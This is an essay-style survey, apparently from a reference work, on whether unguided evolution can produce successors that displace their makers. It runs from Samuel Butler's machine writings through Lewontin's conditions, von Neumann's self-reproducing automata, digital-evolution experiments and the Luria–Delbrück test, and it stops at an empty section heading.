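# Whether blind evolution can produce successors that displace their makers

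## The question and the argument behind it

Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced humans, who design and breed other things on purpose. Since the 1860s, writers have debated whether humans could in turn produce something that replaces them. The earliest extended treatment comes from Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand before he became a novelist. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

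### Butler's rivals and limbs

Butler begins the letter by tracing the rapid progress of machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, and finds it gigantic compared with that of animals and plants. He then asks what sort of creature will follow humans in supremacy over the earth, a question he has often heard debated, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Inventors, he argues, daily give machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, and self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to people.

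The supremacy Butler describes would leave humans alive, standing to machines as horses and dogs now stand to humans. He expects machines to treat people decently, because machines will need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. Butler wavers on whether machines will ever reproduce by themselves. He writes that the delivery of new machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he says machines may develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. Until that happens, machines depend on humans for the survival of their kind. Butler nonetheless closes by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

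Two years later Butler published both sides of the case. An enlarged version of the letter came out in London on 1 July 1865, and on 29 July *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "tipsy night-thoughts"), reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In the second article he corrects the "previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as creatures that will triumph in their own right. He argues that no animal ever reshaped its limbs by forethought, but that humans, from the first ancestor who carried a stick, learned to add limbs outside the body. A railway train, for example, is a foot that five hundred people own at once. Natural selection preserves such limbs as parts of human society. Butler concludes, deadpan, that the rich are more highly organised beings than the poor because they command more limbs. In this account machines advance only as parts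 of humans, not as a separate line of creatures.

Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an imaginary country, contains a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" in which he argues at length that machines are rivals to humans. A second writer in the novel then replies that machines are limbs. The rivalry is darker in the treatise than in the letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes how the treatise's machines live as parasites on the human preference for material gain, while human bodies degenerate from lack of effort.

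It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it for fun. He said he put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible, and that his real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity from 1736. In a preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he wrote of the "specious misuse of analogy". That phrase also describes the weakness of his 1863 letter, which calls the watch a development of the clock, as if one animal had descended from another, and relies on the word "development" for much of its argument. Whether machines or anything else evolve in Darwin's sense depends on conditions that biologists spelled out a century later.

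### What blind selection requires

The most cited list of those conditions is in *The Units of Selection*, where the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, and parents' contribution to future generations correlates with their offspring's. While all three principles hold, the population will change.

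The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the clause about parents and offspring is too strict, because offspring need to inherit only the trait, not the reproductive advantage it gave their parents. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height has by then stopped affecting reproduction. Lewontin's later wording corrects this and requires only variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The variation must also cause the difference in reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes; otherwise the change may be drift, the effect of luck in who breeds.

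The list does not include genes or a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides sooner than the other. Lewontin also describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which an enzyme copied bare molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both took 1.0 minute.

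The three conditions can also be met when someone directs the process. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant for biology. Machines could therefore satisfy all three conditions even if engineers planned every change. Butler partly recognized this when he wrote that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does in nature. The American botanist Asa Gray had made a similar comparison in 1860 with boats, whose owners refit them, keep the best kinds for each use and let the others go out of service.

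Blind selection is therefore narrower than Lewontin's process, because it covers only cases where heritable variants reproduce at different rates and nobody foresees or chooses the outcome. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts a talk given at Cambridge around 1867 in which Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, imagined blind selection among machines. Marshall's machine builds others like itself, the copies vary by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel stay active longest, without any owner choosing among them. In Butler's letter, by contrast, the machines develop through human choice, although humans themselves arose by blind selection.

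### Fitness is not capability

In 1862, before the letter on machines, Butler published a dialogue about the *Origin* that Darwin thought clear and accurate. Its Darwinian speaker explains selection using the example of cats that settlers had brought to New Zealand. Once the cats have eaten most of the quail and larks, famine kills the weak and dull cats, the strongest and smartest survive, and cats gradually improve.

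The example conflates fitness with capability. Fitness is how many descendants a variant leaves in its actual environment, while capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an agent can carry out. A hungry cat may need capability to be fit, but many organisms do not.

Sheer speed of breeding can be enough. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring per head finds no difference between them. The difference lies in the daily growth factor λ, which solves the equation

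1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over ages x, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring produced at that age. For A the answer is 2, and for B it is √2, about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each, ten days give 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B, and A has needed nothing more than a quicker metabolism. Lewontin's example of tumours is grimmer. Cells that escape the body's controls reproduce faster than their neighbours and crowd them out, to the ruin of the organism that houses them all.

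Evidence is mixed on whether better learning helps animals survive and reproduce. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, found that birds slower to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. The same paper reviews experiments in which fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and larvae that competed poorly. In guppies, the benefit of a larger brain depends on the surroundings. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues found that females from lines bred for large brains outperformed small-brained females in a learning task. Critics disputed that larger brains meant better learning, and the team defended its finding in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). The large-brained lines tended to produce fewer young, but *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better alongside predators.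 Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so selection can favour a smaller brain where extra cognition brings little benefit.

Faster learning does not always bring a large disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps from lines bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no loss of lifespan or fecundity. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning fell back towards its old level once the breeders stopped selecting for it, though comfortable laboratory conditions may have hidden others that would appear in the wild. All these studies concern small differences in a few species, so they cannot settle what selection does over hundreds of millions of years. They are still enough to show that the story of the cats cannot assume that the more capable variant spreads just because the fitter one does, which is true almost by definition. Whether the more capable variant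 spreads depends on the environment, so the claim needs evidence.

### Successors and displacement

A descendant successor arises from its predecessor by ordinary reproduction and modification. A constructed successor is built by its predecessor, or brought about by it through means other than reproduction. The machines in Butler's 1863 letter would be constructed successors, while the many-limbed humans in "Lucubratio Ebria" would be descendants.

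A newer form displaces an older one when it causes the older one to lose its place, numbers or control, up to and including extinction. Whether displacement has occurred therefore depends on what caused the loss and on what counts as the older form. Children usually outlive their parents and take over their houses and jobs. This is succession rather than displacement, because the parents die of age and illness, and the family and the species continue through the children.

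Neanderthals disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their range. If the arrival of *Homo sapiens* caused their disappearance, they were displaced. But *Homo sapiens* was neither descended from Neanderthals nor created by them, since the two populations shared a common ancestor. The case is relevant to what happens when two capable forms meet, but not to whether makers are displaced by what they make.

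Humans created dogs by controlling which wolves, and later which dogs, had young. Dogs have not displaced humans, and most of them rely on people for food and shelter. Dogs far outnumber wolves, but humans decide how many of them breed, so a species can be numerous without being in control. Butler's forecast puts humans in the dog's position, numerous and well looked after but no longer in charge. Under the definition above, that is displacement even if nobody dies. George Eliot took the idea further in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), where the narrator foresees machines without consciousness that repair and reproduce themselves on a planet from which humans have vanished.

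### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that blind evolution leads to the displacement of makers by what they have made comes down to four claims:

1. Blind selection can produce agents more capable than those it began with.
2. It is likely to do so, either because evolution has a built-in direction or because many separate routes lead to capable agents.
3. Such agents can give rise to a new kind of reproducer.
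4. The newcomer displaces its makers, and does not merely live alongside them or merge with them.

Butler touched on all four claims. The speaker in his 1862 dialogue comes close to the claim about likelihood when he reasons that, since nobody can set a limit to variation, the present diversity of species "must certainly have come about sooner or later". The argument needs more than this, because unlimited variation and enough time may guarantee diverse life without guaranteeing any particular kind of creature, such as one that builds machines.

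The 1863 letter conceded that machines lacked reproductive organs. *Erewhon* answers that many plants cannot reproduce without bees, and most ants in a colony never breed, yet nobody denies that plants and ants reproduce. Machines made by other machines with human help might then count as a reproducing population, even if no single machine ever copies itself. But this answer weakens the rest of the argument, because humans can stop a population that needs their help to reproduce, much as a farmer can stop a flock from breeding.

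Butler's own writings also contain the best objections to his claim about displacement. If humans and machines need each other, as he writes in the letter, coexistence is a reasonable forecast. If machines are human limbs, as he writes in "Lucubratio Ebria", an apparent takeover is a change within the human lineage. Whether machines are rivals or limbs depends partly on whether the ones that spread do so by helping their owners leave more descendants or by getting themselves copied whatever happens to their owners.

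Even if the claim that capable agents are likely is false, the other three claims still support the conclusion that makers could at some time and place lose their position to what they made, because one fortunate lineage is enough. The stronger conclusion, that succession is the expected course of evolution, also requires the claim about likelihood, and the "can" in the claim about new reproducers must mean something closer to "usually do". The chances of each step multiply, so if life on some planet had an even chance of producing capable agents, those agents had an even chance of producing a new reproducer, and that reproducer had an even chance of displacing them, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in eight. If the chance of capable agents were one in a million, succession would be equally unlikely even if both later steps were certain. Humans already exist, so that first chance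 no longer matters for them. Their prospects depend on whether they produce a new reproducer, which is what people now dispute about AI systems, and on what it then does to them.

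## How unguided selection can build something more capable than its makers

### Whether a cause can give what it lacks

An old principle holds that nothing can give what it does not have. If that is right, a process without intelligence could never produce an intelligent creature. René Descartes gave the principle its best-known form in the Third Meditation (1641), where he writes that a total efficient cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. A stone, for instance, can come only from something that already contains everything in the stone, in the same form or in a higher one. Descartes uses the principle to argue that God exists. He has an idea of an infinite being, and he thinks a finite mind could not have been its source.

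In the second set of objections to the *Meditations*, which Marin Mersenne gathered, critics challenged Descartes's principle that a cause must contain at least as much perfection as its effect. They argued that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, although none of the three is alive. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did have one, sun, rain and earth could not be their total cause. His reply saves the principle by counting whatever the effect turns out to need as part of the total cause.

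Darwin's theory revived the dispute. An anonymous critic complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in place of a wise creator. The philosopher Daniel Dennett identifies the critic as Robert Beverley MacKenzie and dates the complaint to 1868. The critic wrote that, on Darwin's view, a perfect machine can come about although nobody knows how to make one, and he called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd.

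Whether the principle is true depends on what counts as the cause of an animal. If only its parents count, the principle is false whenever chance makes a few offspring better than their parents. If the cause also includes every earlier ancestor, every variant that failed and the surroundings in which it failed, the principle may well be true, but it doesn't rule out unguided evolution, because no part of that cause has to be intelligent. The objection therefore depends on whether small chance improvements can add up to something large.

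### Cumulative selection

The zoologist Richard Dawkins illustrated how they add up in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), using a line from *Hamlet*: "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, and each position can hold one of 26 letters or a space, so the number of possible strings is

27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰.

A computer that tried a billion strings a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to try that many, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

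Dawkins's program started from a random string and copied it repeatedly with occasional random errors. It then bred the next generation from the copy that most resembled a target line, however slightly. Three runs reached the whole line in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

A simplified version of Dawkins's program shows why it finishes so quickly. Suppose each correct letter stays in place once it turns up, and the computer redraws all the others each round. (Dawkins's program did not lock letters, but it usually rejected copies that had lost a correct one.) Each position then needs 27 rounds on average, and the slowest of the 28 needs about 105. The chances would multiply only if all 28 letters had to be right at once.

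Dawkins chose the line before the program ran, and the program scored every string by its distance from that line, so the selection was not blind. He himself called the model misleading in this respect. Nothing in nature measures how close an animal has come to a future design. A half-formed wing spreads through a population only if it already helps its owners, perhaps by keeping them warm or letting them glide. The model also leaves copying unexplained, since the computer does all of it, and its strings never grow beyond 28 characters.

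### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Manufacturing seems to support Descartes. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) notes that industrial production generally loses a great deal of complexity at each stage. In *The general and logical theory of automata* (1951), first given as a talk in 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could avoid this loss.

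He imagined an automaton floating in a reservoir that holds a large supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds. The automaton consists of four things:

1. A constructor, A. Given a coded description of any machine, A collects parts and builds that machine.
2. A copier, B. Given any description, B makes an identical one, without carrying out what it contains.
3. A controller, C, which sets A and B to work in the right order.
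4. A description of A, B and C together. Von Neumann calls the three together D, and their description I_D.

The controller first has A read I_D and build a new D. It then has B copy I_D and inserts the copy into the new machine. Finally, it releases the new machine, which has everything the original had and can reproduce in the same way.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore only has to cover the rest of the machine, which avoids an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. He compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material. Cells use DNA in both ways, though Watson and Crick didn't publish its structure until five years after his talk.

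The description can also cover an extra device, F, which the automaton then builds each time it reproduces. A random change in the part of the description that covers D will usually be fatal, but a change in the part that covers F replaces F with a different device, F′, and leaves reproduction intact. All the descendants then build F′ as well, so the automata have the heritable variation that Lewontin's conditions require.

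The scheme also meets Descartes' demand that a cause contain as much as its effect. The constructor can build things larger and more complicated than itself, which von Neumann finds unsurprising because a more complicated product needs a longer description, and someone or something has to supply it. At each step, the constructor and the description together contain as much as the product. But copying errors can lengthen a description without anyone writing the addition, and the longer version will spread if it reproduces better.

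Von Neumann inferred from this that automata below some minimum level of complication can produce only things less complicated than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or build something more complicated. This is closer to a conjecture than to a theorem. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, he never defined complication precisely, and the synopsis of his fifth lecture in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) calls the loss of complication a "surmise". Nobody ran his design on a computer before he died in 1957. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) adds that he showed how complexity could grow but did not ask what would drive that growth.

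A more complicated automaton is also not always more capable, since F might be useless. Von Neumann remarks in the same lectures that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without naming the environment it works in.

### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida is a computer system in which short programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to test whether mutation and selection could build a function that needs many instructions working together. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 did nothing, so the program could reproduce but could not perform any logic operations.

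Programs that performed any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, which let them reproduce faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logical instruction, and performing EQU requires using it at least five times. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions they rewarded.

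| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference between 46 and 34 per cent could be chance, and EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two functions went unrewarded. So EQU needed some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one. The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU even though they produced more different programs, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million where every function was rewarded. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length.

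The team could follow every step of the successful lineages. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and by a double mutation in the other four. No program ever had offspring very different from itself, yet the lineage eventually did something far beyond its ancestor's abilities. In the lineage the team studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step, immediately after a mutation that destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

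Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that EQU could build on. They answered that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The answer is fair, because Darwin's account of complex organs depends on useful intermediates, and no one told the programs how to compute EQU. But the researchers did choose which tasks Avida rewarded, and they made the rewards rise steeply with difficulty. The experiment could not measure how often natural environments similarly reward simpler functions that lead to complex ones.

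### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics of evolution have argued that this dependence on a helpful environment is fatal. They rely on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose that a search method tries m different points, one after another, and records the sequence of values d that it finds. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

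where the sum runs over every possible function f that assigns values to the points. Averaged over all possible problems, then, no method does better than any other, including picking points at random. The reason is simple. If every assignment of values is equally likely, the points already tried carry no information about the rest. Nine good points in a row leave the tenth just as likely to be bad.

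William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, built on the theorem in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He argues that if selection beats random search on some problem, it must be because the fitness function suits the problem, and that this fit needs explaining. On this view, evolution only moves the designer's work from the organism to the environment. This accurately describes Dawkins's program, because Dawkins put the answer into the scoring.

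The average is the problem, because nearly all the functions in it are noise, in which neighbouring points are unrelated. The mathematician Olle Häggström argued in 2007 that, in such a world, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one. But a human child is born with several dozen new mutations and is usually unharmed by them. A slightly longer leg makes an animal run slightly faster or slower, because the physics of legs is continuous. Wolpert himself reviewed Dembski's argument and found it too vague to refute. He and Macready also showed in 2005 that the theorem fails for some kinds of coevolution, in which players improve by competing with one another.

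Dembski is still right that selection needs structure to work with, and people who build artificial evolving systems run into this need. Shvartzman and Ram, in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to copy its own 100-bit genotype, with copying errors supplying the mutations, and its success at classifying images of handwritten digits determined its fertility. The researchers first had to train a separate network to serve as a genetic code in which small changes to the genotype usually caused small changes in the program or none. They note that with a carelessly designed one, most mutants would not have run at all.

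Engineers supplied the structure in that experiment, but in nature much of it comes from physics and chemistry. Why the universe has regularities at all is a separate question, since the claim here is about what selection does in a universe that has them.

### When the simpler variant wins

A structured environment can reward simplicity as readily as skill. The clearest case comes from Sol Spiegelman's group, whose test-tube RNA Lewontin used as an example of selection. In 1967 Donald Mills, Roy Peterson and Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus, Qβ, into a tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of raw materials. After a while they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they went on doing so, at shorter and shorter intervals. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The full viral RNA has about 4,200 nucleotides by modern counts, so roughly 700 remained. (The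 figure of 218 in many popular accounts appears to come from a smaller RNA that the group sequenced later.)

The shrunken RNA multiplied much faster than the original but could no longer infect bacteria, so its fitness rose while its capability fell. A virus needs genes for its coat and for part of the copying enzyme. The experimenters supplied the enzyme, and the RNA didn't need a coat in the tube, so those genes only slowed copying.

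The ecologist Thomas Ray saw something similar in Tierra, a system of self-copying programs that he described in 1991. The ancestor program, which Ray wrote by hand, had 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead, so they could multiply quickly among hosts but could not reproduce alone. Other lineages kept the ability to copy themselves and still shrank, in one case to 22 instructions.

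In Tierra, however, the loss of ability in one lineage made new abilities useful in another. Once parasites were common, hosts evolved that could resist them, followed by hyper-parasites that took over the parasites' processing time to reproduce themselves. Ray set no tasks, and these behaviours arose from the programs' effects on one another. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also lists symbiosis among the results.

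### Replicators from random code

Avida and Tierra began with a human-written replicator, and Spiegelman's group took theirs from a virus. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tried to start without a replicator. They filled a computer with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. Without rewarding any program for doing well, the system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split it in two again.

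In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. When the researchers stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 3 in 1,000 had seen a takeover, so replicators can rarely have been present from the start. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

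A newer paper from the same Google team partly withdraws that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that could detect a single replicator before it spread. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs uniformly at random took 29 million, but drawing half the bytes from the instructions took only 450,000, and a small further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, although a replicator could not take over without it. The first replicator now looks more like a product of chance, with selection beginning only after it appears.

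The chance that a self-copying program will appear at random depends on the programming language. In one language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested, a single byte can copy itself, and longer replicators soon built on it. In another, SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in billions of executions, though one they planted spread quickly. They suspect that length is a large part of why none appeared.

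These replicators do little besides copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs problems to solve. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 30 per cent to as much as 100 per cent, but programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

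The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of problems solved fell as they displaced programs that could calculate. Later, a compact replicator that needed only a few bytes took over, and the number of solutions recovered and then passed its earlier level. The compact type won partly because mutations broke it less often. It took over even when there were no problems to solve, though more slowly. The bytes it left free, where problem-solving later evolved, were therefore partly a by-product of more robust copying.

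Cicala and colleagues also found that populations needed stepping stones, as in Avida. When the whole population was given a single polynomial, it solved only the simpler ones, even with credit for partly right answers. Populations solved harder ones when about one pairing in twenty drew a partner from anywhere in the system, which let programs that had solved one polynomial become starting points for solving another. Evolving reproduction from scratch did not help populations solve the hard problems. A version with built-in copying solved more of them because its programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. The researchers chose the problems, as in Avida, and all of them were polynomials.

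### How much the first premise can claim

Blind selection can produce agents more capable than those it began with, and the main evidence is the history of life. Early life consisted of cells without nervous systems. Some of their descendants now design machines, and biological evidence indicates that nobody set the tasks along the way. The experiments show how this can happen without a designer's knowledge, but on a far smaller scale. Selection was most nearly blind in Tierra and in the 2024 work with random code, which produced replicators and parasites. In the experiments that produced problem-solvers, people had chosen the problems and arranged the rewards.

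Unguided selection can therefore build something more capable than its makers, but only under certain conditions. Similar variants must do similarly well, useful intermediates must exist, and the environment must not favor losing an ability over keeping it. Spiegelman's RNA met the three basic conditions for evolution by natural selection, yet nearly every change made it simpler. How often lineages in nature meet these stricter conditions, and whether complexity tends to rise over long periods as a result, are separate questions about the history of life.

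## Whether evolution has a built-in direction

People who say that evolution has a direction may mean that useful variations appear because organisms need them. They may mean that life shows a long-term trend, such as towards larger bodies or cleverer animals, even though individual mutations are undirected. Or they may mean that someone outside the process steers it, as a breeder steers a flock. This last kind of direction is not built into evolution, so only the first two could make capable agents likely to evolve without anyone steering.

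### Variation that arises because it is needed

In *Philosophie zoologique* (1809), the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed two causes of change. The first was an inner tendency of living things to become more complex. Lamarck thought simple creatures still exist because nature keeps producing them from lifeless matter, and the newest have only begun to develop. If he was right, any lineage would approach human complexity given enough time. The second cause was new surroundings, which created new needs. An animal that met a need by using an organ more enlarged that organ, and its offspring inherited the enlargement. "Lamarckism" now usually means only this inheritance of acquired characters.

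The theory of orthogenesis, which Wilhelm Haacke named in 1893 and Theodor Eimer popularized, kept the idea of an inner drive but dropped its link with need. Its supporters held that some internal cause pushes a lineage along a fixed line whether or not the results are useful. Their favourite example was the Irish elk, a deer whose antlers supposedly grew larger over generations until they drove the species extinct. In 1974 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould showed that the antlers were about as large as expected for a deer of its size.

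The philosopher Henri Bergson proposed a looser kind of direction in *Creative Evolution* (1907). He argued that a shared impulse, the *élan vital*, runs through all life. He thought this explained why scallops and vertebrates both have elaborate eyes, since accidents were unlikely to have produced them twice. But he rejected a fixed goal, because a process that merely carried out a plan would create nothing new. In his account, the impulse split towards instinct in insects and intelligence in vertebrates, and nobody could have predicted the result.

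Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, predicted that evolution would produce a successor to individual humans by uniting them rather than displacing them. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. He believed that human minds already formed a thinking layer around the earth, and he expected them to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in a 1961 review that Teilhard used scientific words such as "energy" as metaphors and then reasoned as if he had meant them literally.

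Butler had denied animals any such forethought in "Lucubratio Ebria", but he too came to believe in purpose. In *Evolution, Old and New* (1879) he sided with Lamarck and with Charles Darwin's grandfather Erasmus. He now argued that organisms want things and slightly adjust their habits and bodies to get them, and that their offspring inherit these adjustments as a kind of unconscious memory. He thought no creature plans far ahead, just as the early improvers of the steam engine did not foresee the ocean liner. In *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887) he accepted that selection removes the unfit, but denied that accident could supply most of the improvements it preserves. If he was right, the evolution of machine-builders from the first cells was not blind, because a little foresight guided it.

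### The fluctuation test

Bergson's impulse and Teilhard's Omega Point are hard to test, but the idea that organisms produce useful variations on demand is easier to test. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück did so using the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T1, a virus that kills it. A few cells in a large culture always survive the virus and grow into resistant colonies. Either contact with the virus makes these cells resistant, or accidental mutations made them resistant before the virus arrived.

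*Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes how Luria and Delbrück spread samples from a single culture on plates coated with the virus, and did the same with many cultures that had grown separately. If resistance arises on contact with the virus, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, so the number of resistant cells should vary no more between separate cultures than between samples from one culture. In both cases the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

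If resistance arises beforehand, the timing of each mutation matters. An early mutant has many descendants by the time the virus arrives and a late one has few, so *Variation in Mutant Prevention Concentrations* notes that a rare early event can have a drastic effect. Suppose a culture doubles until it contains N cells, and each cell has a small chance μ of mutating per generation. The culture had N/2ᵏ cells k generations before the end, so about μN/2ᵏ mutations occurred then, and each left 2ᵏ resistant descendants. Every generation therefore adds about μN to the average count. But its contribution to the variance is

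(μN/2ᵏ) × (2ᵏ)² = μN × 2ᵏ,

which doubles with each generation further back. A few cultures should contain huge numbers of resistant cells and most should contain few or none.

Luria and Delbrück found that the number of resistant colonies varied far more between separate cultures than between samples from the same culture. In one set of ten samples from a single culture, the counts ranged from 13 to 26. In one set of twenty separate cultures, eleven had no resistant colonies, while three had 35, 64 and 107. The mean across the twenty was about 11 and the variance about 700, which is about sixty times the variance expected if resistance arose on contact with the virus. *What is mutation?* recounts that Joshua and Esther Lederberg later obtained similar results for resistance to many antibiotics.

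Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that biologists have since discovered other ways in which bacteria resist viruses, and that a different strain might have made the results harder to interpret. Some bacteria, for example, have a defence called CRISPR-Cas that copies fragments of a virus's DNA into their genome, and their descendants inherit the fragments. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* likens this to Lamarck's theory. CRISPR-Cas does resemble what Lamarck described, but it supplies only one kind of useful change and presumably arose by ordinary mutation and selection.

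The test could also have missed mutation on demand, because T1 kills so quickly that a cell capable of it might have no time to mutate. The yeast geneticist Carl Lindegren had already argued that cells direct their own mutations, and *Crossing paths and avoiding catastrophe* reports that his colleagues rejected this as Lamarckism. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues revived the idea using starvation, which kills slowly. They put *E. coli* cells that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Mutants that could digest it kept appearing after plating, and mutations from before plating did not seem to explain their rate or timing.

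Later experiments did not support directed mutation. Starving cells also acquired many useless mutations, as *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes. Biologists still disagreed about why the useful ones were so common. One camp thought that starvation switches on stress responses that raise the mutation rate. The other thought that because the faulty gene still works slightly, cells with extra copies of it can grow a little on lactose, giving more chances for a repair. *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* (Hastings, Slack and colleagues, 2004) described two kinds of recovered cell, one with a compensating mutation and the other with more than twenty times the usual number of gene copies. In 2010, *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* argued against extra copies as a step toward repair, because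 some colonies consisted only of repaired cells from as early as the two-cell stage.

In both explanations, according to *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress*, mutations occur independently of their effect on fitness. Starvation makes a bacterium mutate more, without favouring the mutations that would help it. The extra mutations can speed up adaptation, but they give a lineage no tendency towards intelligence.

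### Gould's wall

Evolution can trend toward greater complexity without directed mutations, because selection could still push most lineages that way, and the trend may arise even without that push. In *Full House* (1996), Gould argued that life began close to the simplest form that can live, so as lineages multiplied and varied, they had almost no room to become simpler, and some became more complex. Bacteria stayed near this minimum complexity and are still the most common organisms.

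A random walk shows how much a wall can do. Imagine a walker who starts at a wall and takes 100 steps of one unit each. Away from the wall, each step is equally likely to go out or back. At the wall, the only possible step is outwards. The average distance at the end is

100 × C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 steps,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways of choosing 50 things from 100. Without the wall, steps in the two directions would cancel and the average position would be the starting point. Among a thousand such walkers, the one furthest out will usually be more than thirty steps away, even though none of them has any preference for going outwards.

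In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea distinguished driven trends, in which most lineages tend to move the same way, from passive trends, in which a lineage moves like a random walker, as likely to step back as to go further however far it has already gone. He applied this distinction to intelligence in primates. If its rise was driven, we may expect more of it, but if it was passive, species as clever as humans are as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. Under a passive trend, we should therefore expect variety and the maximum to increase, but we can't expect any given lineage to keep improving.

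### Testing for a driven trend

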